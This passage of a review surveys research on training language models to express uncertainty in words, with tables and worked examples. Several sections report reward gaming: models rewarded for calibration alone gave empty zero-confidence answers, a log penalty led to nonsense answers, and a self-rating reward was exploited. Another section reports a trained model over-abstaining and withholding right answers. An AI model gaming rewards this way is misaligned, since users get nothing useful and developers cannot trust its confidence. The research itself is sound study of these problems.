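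### Stating confidence after the answer

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, either as a number such as "61%" or as a level such as "medium". They labelled each answer to an arithmetic problem with GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. A correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 was generally bad at multiplying two-digit numbers.

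After training on addition and subtraction, GPT-3 was fairly well calibrated on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its average calibration error was 16 percentage points, compared with 31 for stating the same confidence every time. But on multiplication and division, its error was 19 points, compared with 9 for stating the same confidence every time. The researchers kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so the method did not reduce accuracy.

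Arithmetic has no rare entities, but a developer could use the same labelling method for questions about them. For example, labelling every answer about a minor footballer's birth date with the model's average accuracy on such dates would teach the model the same shortcut.

### Training a model on how a listener reacts

A developer can also skip the explicit estimate and train the model on whether its wording would lead somebody to the right decision. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, did this with a simulated listener:

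1. A model, Mistral 7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The prompt told it to show how confident it was.
2. A second copy of Mistral 7B played the listener and decided whether to accept each reply. The researchers told it to judge only the phrasing and removed the answer itself from the text, because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given too.
3. The researchers checked which answers were right and paired better replies with worse ones.
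4. They trained the first model to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Training used only the order of the four possible cases. In a later test with people, the researchers gave each case a number of points:

| Answer | Listener's decision | Rank in training | Points in the human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | Joint best | +1 |
| Wrong | Reject | Joint best | +1 |
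| Right | Reject | Third | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Accept | Worst | −1 |

A hedge on a wrong answer scores the same as a confident right answer, and an unnecessary hedge scores higher than a confident error. With these scores, accepting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 57% likely to be right.

Five people recruited online took part in the human test, which presented the model's replies as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. After leaving out questions to which the participants knew the answer, the results were:

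| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which raised the AUROC of their decisions from 0.54 to 0.70. This is the most direct evidence that training a model's wording can help readers, although it comes from only five people and fewer than 80 questions per version.

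Hedging may not explain all of the improvement, because the trained model also abstained much more often. On a larger set of 1,000 questions, it declined to answer about a quarter, although its training examples included no abstentions. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. The original model had answered a third of the declined questions correctly, so abstaining withheld a fair number of right answers. Accuracy fell by 10 and 12 points for two other models without chatbot training, but by only 1 to 6 points for the chatbot versions of all three.

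The reward also doesn't specify how a model should sound convincing. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong, but it also gave more detail when it was right and sometimes became rude. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered correctly and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Extra detail is a risky signal of correctness, because longer explanations made readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study more confident but no better at spotting errors.

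Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test their trained model on rare entities, but they did test it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. Its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

### Choosing a hedge from a list

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and adjust its answers afterwards. Like Wang and colleagues, they represent confidence as a probability distribution. They use a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its average is α ÷ (α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows.

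The best version of the method works like this:

1. The model answers a question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The size of the largest group becomes α, and the number of remaining answers becomes β.
2. A formula corrects the average for the model's usual overconfidence: new average = σ(w × log-odds of the old average + b). The researchers set w and b using questions with known answers and keep α + β the same.
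3. The system searches a list of hedging phrases for the five whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the original answer using those phrases as a guide.

To build the list, the researchers had a model insert each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, and the researchers fitted a distribution to the ratings.

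Suppose 8 of 20 answers give the same date for Messam's birth. Then α is 8, β is 12, and the average is 0.4. If fitting the correction gave w = 1 and b = −1 (invented values), the new average would be about 0.2. The system would then look for phrases that readers take to mean roughly 20%, whereas methods that target intrinsic confidence would use the original 40%.

The researchers tested five open models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the averages across models, with the calibration errors calculated from the results for each model:

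| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: original answers | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error: prompted to hedge | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Calibration error: rewritten | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AUROC: original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC: prompted to hedge | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUROC: rewritten | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Rewriting cut the calibration error by roughly half or more, while prompting the models to hedge barely changed it. AUROC improved less, so much of the better calibration must come from sounding less sure overall. The agreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on each set, so even perfect rewriting could not have done much better.

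The "readers" were the same three small models that had rated the phrases on the list, so the test partly measures whether their ratings are consistent with their earlier ones. Their ratings did have a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of sentences from Tao and colleagues' study, but Yeh and colleagues did not test whether the rewritten answers helped people. Their paper uses "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise a reader, which concerns correctness rather than the model's own consistency.

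The method should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the rewriting step has to preserve the meaning. Its main drawback is the computing needed to generate 20 answers for every question and then do the grouping and rewriting.

Yeh and colleagues tested whether a correction learned on one question set works on another. The models were right 72% of the time on MMLU and about half the time on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. A correction learned on MMLU reduced calibration error by 31% on SQuAD 2.0 and 34% on TruthfulQA, compared with 59% and 45% for corrections learned on those sets. The study did not test rare entities, but something similar would probably happen with them. A correction fitted on questions about famous people would lower the model's confidence a little, when answers about obscure people need a much larger reduction.

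### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train reasoning models with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, like most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. The researchers had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtracted a penalty called the Brier score:

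reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A fully confident right answer scores 1, a fully confident wrong answer scores -1, and a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The model therefore does best by stating p. Its expected score is then p², which grows with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

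In the earlier example, 1984 was the model's top guess for Messam's birth year, with 40% of its replies, and 1985 had 25%. If those percentages were also the chances of being right, the average rewards would be:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100% | −0.20 |
| 1984 | 70% | 0.07 |
| 1984 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 1985 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0% | 0 |

Under the usual reward, the first three rows would all earn 0.4.

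The reward must include credit for being right. When the researchers rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The type of penalty matters too. With a logarithmic penalty, answering 1984 with 40% confidence would earn −0.27 on average, so a nonsense answer with zero confidence would score higher. A model trained with that penalty on a simple prediction game did this almost every time, although one trained on ordinary questions did not.

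For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would meet questions it could not answer reliably. They then tested it on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, giving it no passages for the last two. "Usual" is the same model trained with the usual reward, and "new" is the version trained with the Brier penalty:

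| | Right: usual | Right: new | Calibration error: usual | Calibration error: new | AUROC: usual | AUROC: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. The new version wrote longer replies, averaging 249 tokens on HotpotQA compared with 92, because it included an analysis of its uncertainty before its confidence level. Without that analysis, its replies averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, still far below 0.37.

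Of the tests used in these studies, SimpleQA comes closest to testing rare entities, and the method did worst on it. The model answered only 12% of the questions correctly, but a calibration error of 0.34 suggests that its stated confidence averaged around 46%. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.60. Training on questions with supporting passages evidently only partly prepared the model to estimate how reliably it recalls obscure facts.

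A separate program that predicted whether the usual model's answers were right had a calibration error of 0.06 on SimpleQA. But its AUROC was only 0.60, and its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.37. It probably gave low confidence to nearly everything outside its training set, which looks well calibrated when nearly every answer is wrong. A test of only obscure questions can't detect this problem, so developers should also test on famous subjects.

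Annick Bricaud won the Oceanography Society's 2018 Jerlov Award, a prize for ocean optics. When given a SimpleQA question about who won, the usual model answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The new version answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and its analysis included the comment that he was not well known in the field. The answer was still wrong, but a reader would have good reason to check it. The analysis was less trustworthy than the confidence figure, because it also included a claim that the society's website did not name the winner, and the model had no way to look that up.

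The training rewards are based on a numerical confidence score, so they don't directly teach a model to write "I'm not sure, but I think". A developer could show readers the number or use it to choose a hedge from a list like the one Yeh and colleagues built. Damani and colleagues did not test either option with readers. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier penalty and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, but a developer would still have to put that confidence into words that readers interpret correctly.

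## How can a model be trained to report its own uncertainty in words?

The methods above match a model's wording to its chance of being right. The methods below aim for faithful calibration. As Yona, Geva and Matias use the term, "I am confident" means only that the model would likely repeat its answer. These methods range from changing the prompt to reinforcement learning, which has given the best results so far.

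### Changing the prompt

*MetaFaith* leaves the model as it is and changes its instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. They tried three strategies:

- Tell the model to reflect on its confidence before it answers.
- Tell the model that it has high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning an accurate sense of its own confidence.
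- Add a list of hedges to that claim, each with the probability people gave it in a survey, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.21 for "unlikely".

Adding the list worked best. To find out which part mattered, the researchers also tested the list without the claim about self-awareness. These are the cMFG scores on PopQA, with ranges where the prompts by GPT-4o and Claude gave different results:

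| | Told to hedge if uncertain | With the list | With the list and the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

The paper calls the claim of self-awareness crucial, but the list accounts for about half of Gemini's gain and more than half of the other models' gains. No score is above 0.75, which is what a model would get by using the same heavy hedge on every answer.

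Compared with the simple instruction to hedge, average accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points for 4 of 14 models and stayed level or rose for the other 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, later reported drops in accuracy of 3 to 4 points for all four small models tested.

Two PopQA examples in *MetaFaith* show how the simple instruction can fail. In one, GPT-4o mini named A. R. Rahman as the producer of the Indian film *Yuva* without hedging, although its intrinsic confidence was only 0.40. Rahman composed the film's music, so the model may have replaced the right name with a familiar one associated with the film.

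In the other example, GPT-4o mini was asked who wrote *The New Troy*, a work by Alexandre Dumas. It replied that the author was uncertain, and it gave much the same answer nearly every time. The researchers' method therefore gave the reply an intrinsic confidence of 1 and a decisiveness of 0.35, and they list it as a mismatch. But if the model cannot identify the author, consistently saying so is honest, so this example is more of a problem for the measure than for the model.

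### Steering and fine-tuning

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, usually by adding a pattern of numbers that researchers have linked to a feature of the output. Ji and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust verbal uncertainty, or how unsure a model's wording sounds. Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. It also relies on probes that researchers must define in advance, and Liu and colleagues say this makes it hard to extend to new settings.

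Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching language models to faithfully express their uncertainty*, fine-tuned the model on answers hedged to match its confidence. They estimated that confidence from how much its repeated answers to a question agreed, and added the hedges with sentence templates. If 40% of a model's answers gave 1984 as Jerome Messam's birth year, a template might produce "It is somewhat doubtful that Jerome Messam was born in 1984."

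The templates can make a model's wording repetitive and strange. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and asked it who produced the film *Compliance*. One reply was "It is quite likely that the producer of "Compliance" is unknown to me." The model had learned to hedge every sentence, even one saying it didn't know. The same problem arose with *The New Troy*, because a measure based on agreement treats "I don't know" as another claim the model can be sure or unsure about.

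Fine-tuning left Llama's accuracy at 31% across ten question sets but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 55% to 38%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on PopQA raised its faithfulness score by 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, but by only 0.04 on PopQA, and lowered it by 0.09 on SimpleQA. These results don't support their claim that the method mostly helps on questions similar to those used in training.

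### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues train a model to give a number for its confidence in each sentence, then use a second model to turn the numbers into hedges.

The first model begins with a short round of fine-tuning to learn the format. The main training uses 2,000 PopQA questions and works like this:

1. The model answers a question 32 times and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence.
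2. Another model estimates the intrinsic confidence in each sentence by checking it against the other answers.
3. Each answer earns a reward, mostly for stating a confidence close to the intrinsic confidence.
4. The model rates how well its stated confidence matches its true confidence. If an answer is more faithful than average for the group, an accurate rating gives it extra weight.
5. Training makes answers with above-average results more likely and the others less likely.

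For an answer of one sentence, with stated confidence c and intrinsic confidence g, the main reward is:

faithfulness reward = 1 − (c − g)²

This has a weight of 12 in the total reward. A correct answer earns 1 more point. Matching the truth earns a small reward of 1 − (c − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The remaining rewards are for following the format.

The extra weight depends on the model's rating of its own performance:

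Z = 1 − (model's rating − actual match)²

The actual match is the share of sentences in which c is within 0.10 of g. Training multiplies the lead that answers with above-average faithfulness have over the average by 1 + Z, which is always between 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues reason that a model can improve more easily if it can assess its own performance.

Suppose the model gives 1984 as Messam's birth year, and its intrinsic confidence in that answer is 0.40. The average faithfulness reward in the group is 0.80, which counts as 9.6 points after weighting (the numbers are invented). Three possible answers would have these results:

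| Stated confidence | Model's rating of the match | Weighted reward | Lead over the average | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 11.97 | 2.37 | 1.99 | 4.72 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 11.97 | 2.37 | 1.36 | 3.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 9.00 | −0.60 | none | −0.60 |

The first two answers state the same suitable confidence, but training reinforces the first more strongly because the model also correctly assessed its performance as good. The third answer states far too much confidence, so training makes it less likely.

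Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding accurate ratings directly. A model can exploit this by stating unsuitable confidences and correctly predicting that they won't match. Some versions scored slightly higher for faithfulness than the multiplier in the same comparison, but their accuracy was between 21% and 31%, compared with 41% for the multiplier.

### Turning the scores into hedges

To put the scores into words, the researchers collected people's ratings of hedging phrases from the survey behind *MetaFaith*'s list and from Tao and colleagues' study. They sorted the phrases by rating into ranges 0.05 wide. For each sentence, the system picks 20 phrases from the range matching its score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer using some of them. This rewriting step can also adapt the style to the audience, so a developer can change how the hedges sound without retraining the model.

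The rewritten answers about *Compliance* sound much more natural. One gave Sophia Lin as the producer, with a note that the model wasn't very confident, and another gave Magnolia Pictures as a "best guess".

Three graduate students compared the rewritten answers with those of the model fine-tuned on templates. The rewritten answers won at least 95% of the comparisons for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability for the user. These comparisons mostly test the rewriting, since only one system had a second model to improve its prose. The study didn't test whether the hedges helped anybody decide which answers to check.

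### Results on rare entities

Of the ten question sets, PopQA and SimpleQA come closest to testing rare entities. These are the cMFG* scores for Qwen3-8B, with accuracy across all ten sets:

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | SimpleQA | Average of ten sets | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on templates | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 38% |
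| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback: scores | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback: hedges | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 57% |

The method raised scores above those of much larger models. With a prompt like *MetaFaith*'s, GPT-5 scored 0.50 on PopQA and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62. But those two models answered 69% and 78% of questions correctly across the ten sets, so most users would still find them more useful.

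Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as Qwen3-8B after the same training, scoring 0.81 on PopQA and 0.80 on SimpleQA for its hedged answers. Comparing these results with Llama's scores before training, or with the *MetaFaith* prompt, may mix two measures. Those earlier scores match the ones in *MetaFaith* to two decimal places on all ten sets, and *MetaFaith* used the older cMFG measure. The new method is still well ahead when Liu and colleagues score everything with cMFG.

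Hedging every answer equally can't explain these results. Even in a version without the extra weight, Llama's faithfulness on PopQA was 0.71 for its least consistent answers and 0.90 for its most consistent ones. A model that gave every answer 50% confidence would score about 0.55 in both groups.

The results on new kinds of question are less impressive than they seem, though. Liu and colleagues say they trained on a single dataset, but the preliminary fine-tuning used questions from all ten datasets, with a confidence score for each sentence. They also chose the version of each model that was most faithful on the PopQA test questions, which probably inflates the PopQA scores a little.

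The effect on accuracy depends on the training questions. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on three other question sets instead of PopQA, its average faithfulness was almost as high, at 0.81, but its accuracy fell from 55% before training to between 41% and 47%.

### Which parts of the method matter

Each model helped choose its own 2,000 training questions. It answered PopQA questions, hedging where it was unsure, then rated from 0 to 100 how well its wording matched its confidence. The training set combined the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. Training on only the highest-rated questions made the model overconfident in answers it gave inconsistently, while training on only the lowest-rated made it underconfident in answers it gave consistently.

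These are the average cMFG* scores with parts of the method removed (the last row is approximate):

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| No extra weight for accurate ratings | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Random training questions | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| No preliminary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues report that metacognitive feedback improves on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen3-8B, which ordinary reinforcement learning had made slightly less faithful. For Llama and two smaller Qwen3 models, metacognitive feedback raised the average score by 0.07. On PopQA alone, the gains for the four models ranged from 0.01 to 0.10.

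Choosing the questions instead of picking them at random probably also protects accuracy, but only slightly. Qwen3-8B was right 57% of the time with chosen questions, and two tables in the appendix give 53% for random ones. The main text gives 23% for random questions, which is probably a misprint.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. These are some of the changes the researchers tried with Llama:

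| Setting | cMFG* | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 1 + Z, match within 0.10 | 0.84 | 41% |
| Multiplier of Z | 0.69 | 17% |
| Multiplier of 2 + Z | 0.76 | 22% |
| Match within 0.05 | 0.74 | 28% |

Z alone can be expected to do badly because it can push a faithful answer with a poor self-rating below a less faithful one. It is less clear why 2 + Z should halve the accuracy. A developer using this method on another model would probably have to search for suitable settings again.

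### Errors that a model repeats

A perfectly faithful model would still state an error plainly if it repeated that error every time. Liu and colleagues' small reward for matching the truth pulls the other way, but not by much. With weights of 12 and 1, the stated confidence that earns the most is:

best c = (12 × g + a) ÷ 13

The multiplier can bring it even closer to g. Without the multiplier, the results are:

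| Answer | Intrinsic confidence | Best confidence if right | Best confidence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given every time | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Given 40% of the time | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The best confidence therefore differs by only 0.08 between a true answer and a false one. A confidence of 0.92 is also the survey's average for "almost certain", so if a model always gave the wrong date for Messam, the system could end up telling the user that he was almost certainly born on 20 February 1984.

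None of these studies reports how often models repeat the same wrong answer about a rare entity. The Brier scores that Liu and colleagues report do suggest that consistency can be a poor guide to truth. These compare intrinsic confidence with correctness, and lower scores are better. After the full training, Llama scored 0.26 across the ten sets and was right 41% of the time. Giving every answer a confidence of 41% would score:

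0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.24

By Brier score, Llama's consistency was slightly less informative than its overall accuracy. Consistency may still have helped to rank Llama's answers, because the Brier score also penalises overconfidence. Qwen3-8B's consistency did better, scoring 0.19 compared with about 0.25 for a constant confidence.

The problem probably varies with the type of question. There are hundreds of plausible birthdays, so a model that is guessing may give a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai, and that inconsistency would produce a suitable hedge. A birthplace or an occupation often has an obvious default, such as a large city or "actor", which a model could easily give every time. The version of PopQA in these studies includes both, but the published scores combine them with questions about films and books. Separate scores for birthplaces and occupations would show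 whether faithful models state default guesses too firmly.

Developers could also give the truth more weight in the reward. Take a type of question on which a model always repeats its answer and is right only 20% of the time. If it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the confidence that earns the most on average is:

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on truth | Best stated confidence |
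|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The bottom row is the target that Damani and colleagues used, and it gives the reader a much better warning. To reach it, the model has to learn that it is usually wrong on such questions, which it cannot learn from its repeated answers. Developers would have to supply the correct answers for enough obscure people during training.

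## Can a model hedge the right parts of a long answer?

Models have had only partial success so far at hedging the right parts of a long answer. Researchers have trained small models to express doubt about particular facts, but the trained models also leave out many facts they could have stated correctly.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Jerome Messam. The model writes that he played Canadian football as a running back and was born in Hamilton, Ontario. If the user asked again, it would give the same profession every time but often a different birthplace (the behaviour is invented). It could warn the reader in several ways:

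| Warning | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| "Some of these details may be inaccurate." | Something may be wrong, but not what |
| "I'm not sure where he was born." | The model can't supply the birthplace |
| "He may have been born in Hamilton, but I'm not sure." | The birthplace is a guess to check |

The general disclaimer gives no more reason to doubt Hamilton than to doubt the football. This matters for biographies because they often mix reliable and fabricated claims in one answer. *IUQ* (2026) found that models did this more often when writing about people than on a broader set of topics.

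### How many unknown facts do models flag?

It is hard to compare models on open-ended biographies, because one may express doubt about a birthplace that another never mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, solved this by listing the facts that each answer must cover. For the film *V for Vendetta*, the list includes its running time, producer and production designer. The test has 3,932 such requests about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and pairs each fact with a short question. It works in three steps:

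1. The researchers ask the model each short question five times. If all five answers are wrong, they class the fact as unknown to the model. One right answer is enough to class it as known.
2. They ask for a paragraph covering all the listed facts and tell the model to express uncertainty about any it is unsure of.
3. GPT-4o compares the paragraph with Wikidata and marks each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

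"Uncertain" covers both hedged guesses and statements such as "I don't know where he was born". A fact the paragraph leaves out counts as incorrect.

Here is an invented result for 100 facts:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| Unknown | 2 | 32 | 6 | 40 |

The paper's five measures would then be:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
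| Unknown facts flagged as uncertain | 6 ÷ 40 | 15% |
| Expressions of doubt that concern unknown facts | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Known facts stated correctly | 48 ÷ 60 | 80% |
| Accuracy of facts stated without doubt | 50 ÷ 90 | 56% |
| Facts handled properly overall | (48 + 6) ÷ 100 | 54% |

The ten models tested were all from 2024 or earlier. Although the prompt asked for uncertainty, they rarely flagged unknown facts in their paragraphs, with rates from 0.8% for Llama 3 70B to 6.0% for GPT-4. Eight of the ten flagged more unknown facts when answering one short question at a time, but no model exceeded 5.4% in that format.

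The paper contradicts itself on whether open or closed models express doubt more accurately. According to its results table, 37–58% of the open models' expressions of doubt concerned unknown facts, compared with 8–32% for the closed models. But the open models generally knew less, so more of their doubts would fall on unknown facts even if they placed them at random. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the rate that random placement would give:

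| Model | Unknown facts flagged | Doubts that concern unknown facts | Share of all facts unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.0% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 32% | 25% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.0% | 58% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.1% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 40% | 23% |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B did about as well as chance. Llama 3 70B did clearly better, but it expressed doubt about only one fact in roughly 200.

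These results don't show whether models flag more facts about rare entities than about common ones. The researchers chose entities of varied frequency, measured by the number of properties each has in Wikidata, but did not break down the results by frequency. Their examples include Jackie Chan, Amazon and Pluto.

### Replacing false claims with doubt

The same group had already developed a training method. In *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they built the training examples from a model's own answers:

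1. The model writes a long answer. GPT-4o splits it into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia or search results.
2. GPT-4o rewrites some of the false claims as expressions of doubt. A false date of birth, for instance, becomes "I am not sure when he was born". True claims stay as they are.
3. GPT-4o joins the claims into a corrected answer, and the researchers fine-tune the model on many such answers.
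4. GPT-4o also writes a bad version, which doubts true claims and states false ones plainly. In a second round of training, the model learns to prefer the corrected answer to the original, and the original to the bad version.

The rewriting in step 2 deletes the guess, which is closer to abstaining on one fact than to hedging it. A reader of Messam's biography would learn that the birthplace is missing but would not get Hamilton as a lead to check.

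The method also teaches the model to leave things out. To keep the text readable, the researchers limited expressions of doubt to 20% of the claims in a corrected answer:

false claims rewritten = the smaller of (0.25 × true claims) and (all false claims)

If a biography has 12 true claims and 18 false ones, the corrected answer contains the true claims and three of the false ones rewritten as expressions of doubt. It omits the other 15 false claims.

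The biographies written by Mistral 7B show the same pattern. These are averages per biography:

| | Before training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 17.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| False claims | 27.9 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Expressions of doubt | Not counted | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Accuracy of plain claims | 38.8% | 54.5% | 65.4% |

The trained model made 21 fewer false claims but expressed only about six doubts, so it left out most of those false claims instead of hedging them. It also made five fewer true claims. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 71.4%.

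Training did make the doubts more specific. Models that were only prompted to express uncertainty often wrote something like "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life", which doesn't help a reader judge a particular date. After training, dates accounted for 39% of Llama's expressions of doubt and 26% of Mistral's. Some doubts were unnecessary, though. When the researchers turned the doubted facts into short questions, Llama answered about 29% of them correctly.

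Editing one claim at a time can produce odd text. In one training example, the writer says that Suthida became Queen Consort of Thailand, then says they do not know her royal title. In another case, the trained model wrote that the identity of Aegon the Conqueror's parents "remains uncertain". Aegon is a character in George R. R. Martin's novels, and a reader could easily think the books leave the question open.

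People who compared the answers preferred the version trained with the 20% limit, rating its answers the most helpful. They said it was useful to know which important facts the model lacked, such as a date of birth. Raising the limit to 60% made answers less helpful and less fluent.

### The cost in known facts

*UNCLE* compares this training with training on short answers, in which a model learns to say that a question is beyond its knowledge, and with a mixture containing 70% long answers. All three versions used the same number of training examples.

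Training Llama 3 8B on long answers raised the share of unknown facts it flagged from 1.1% to 40.7%, but lowered the share of known facts it stated correctly from 81.6% to 57.6%. The share of all facts it handled properly barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

The published scores can be converted into approximate results for 1,000 facts:

| Llama 3 8B, long answers | Correct | Incorrect or left out | Uncertain |
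|---|---|---|---|
| Told to express uncertainty | 574 | 416 | 10 |
| Also shown ten examples | 537 | 388 | 75 |
| Trained on short answers | 507 | 387 | 106 |
| Trained on the mixture | 448 | 318 | 234 |
| Trained on long answers | 380 | 358 | 262 |

Training on long answers removed 194 correct statements but only 58 incorrect or missing ones. The mixture did better on both measures and was the best version of Mistral 7B overall.

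In *UNCLE*, the accuracy of plain claims fell from 58.0% to 51.5%, whereas in *LoGU* it rose sharply. Part of the difference is probably due to how the two papers score missing facts. A biography that omits a doubtful birthplace becomes more accurate in *LoGU*, but *UNCLE* counts the omission as an error.

Training did help the model choose which facts to doubt. It expressed doubt about 40.7% of unknown facts and, by the same calculation, about 17% of known ones:

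AUROC = 0.5 + (0.407 − 0.172) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.62

Before training, this figure was 0.50, no better than chance. Whether the improvement is worth the lost facts depends on the reader. The overall score weights stating a known fact and flagging an unknown one equally, but someone writing an encyclopedia entry may care much more about avoiding a false birthplace.

The ability to flag unknown facts in short answers barely carried over to long ones. The version trained on short answers flagged only 13.4% of unknown facts in its paragraphs. The version trained on long answers flagged 71.3% in short answers, although there too it gave fewer correct answers to questions it could answer.

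### Training on readers' forecasts

*LoGU* teaches a model either to state a fact or to say that it is unsure. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to express degrees of confidence throughout a long answer. They consider the model calibrated for a reader if its text leads that reader to make calibrated forecasts. For example, someone who has read a biography might be asked "Where was he born?" and give a probability to each possible answer. The forecasts are calibrated if, over many such questions, answers given a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time.

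Under this definition, the model can use percentages, ordinary hedges or a list of alternatives, as long as the reader interprets them correctly. The same biography could be calibrated for one reader and not for another who understands "probably" differently.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA questions, which they turned into requests for a paragraph:

1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to each request.
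2. A larger model summarises them in one paragraph and bases the confidence of each claim on how often it appeared.
3. The researchers fine-tune Llama on these summaries, so that it learns to express confidence without having to write many drafts.
4. They train a simulated reader, made of two models. One lists the possible answers it finds in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.
5. Llama writes new paragraphs, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead the simulated reader to give the right answer a high probability.

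Steps 1 to 3 aim at faithful calibration, since they express in words how consistent the model is with itself. In the paper's example, the question is which band sang "No Distance Left to Run". If 90% of the paragraphs name Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary gives those percentages. The song is by Blur, so the summary would be faithful but badly misleading.

The reward in step 5 corrects for errors like this. Apart from penalties for probabilities that don't add up to 1 and for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, it is:

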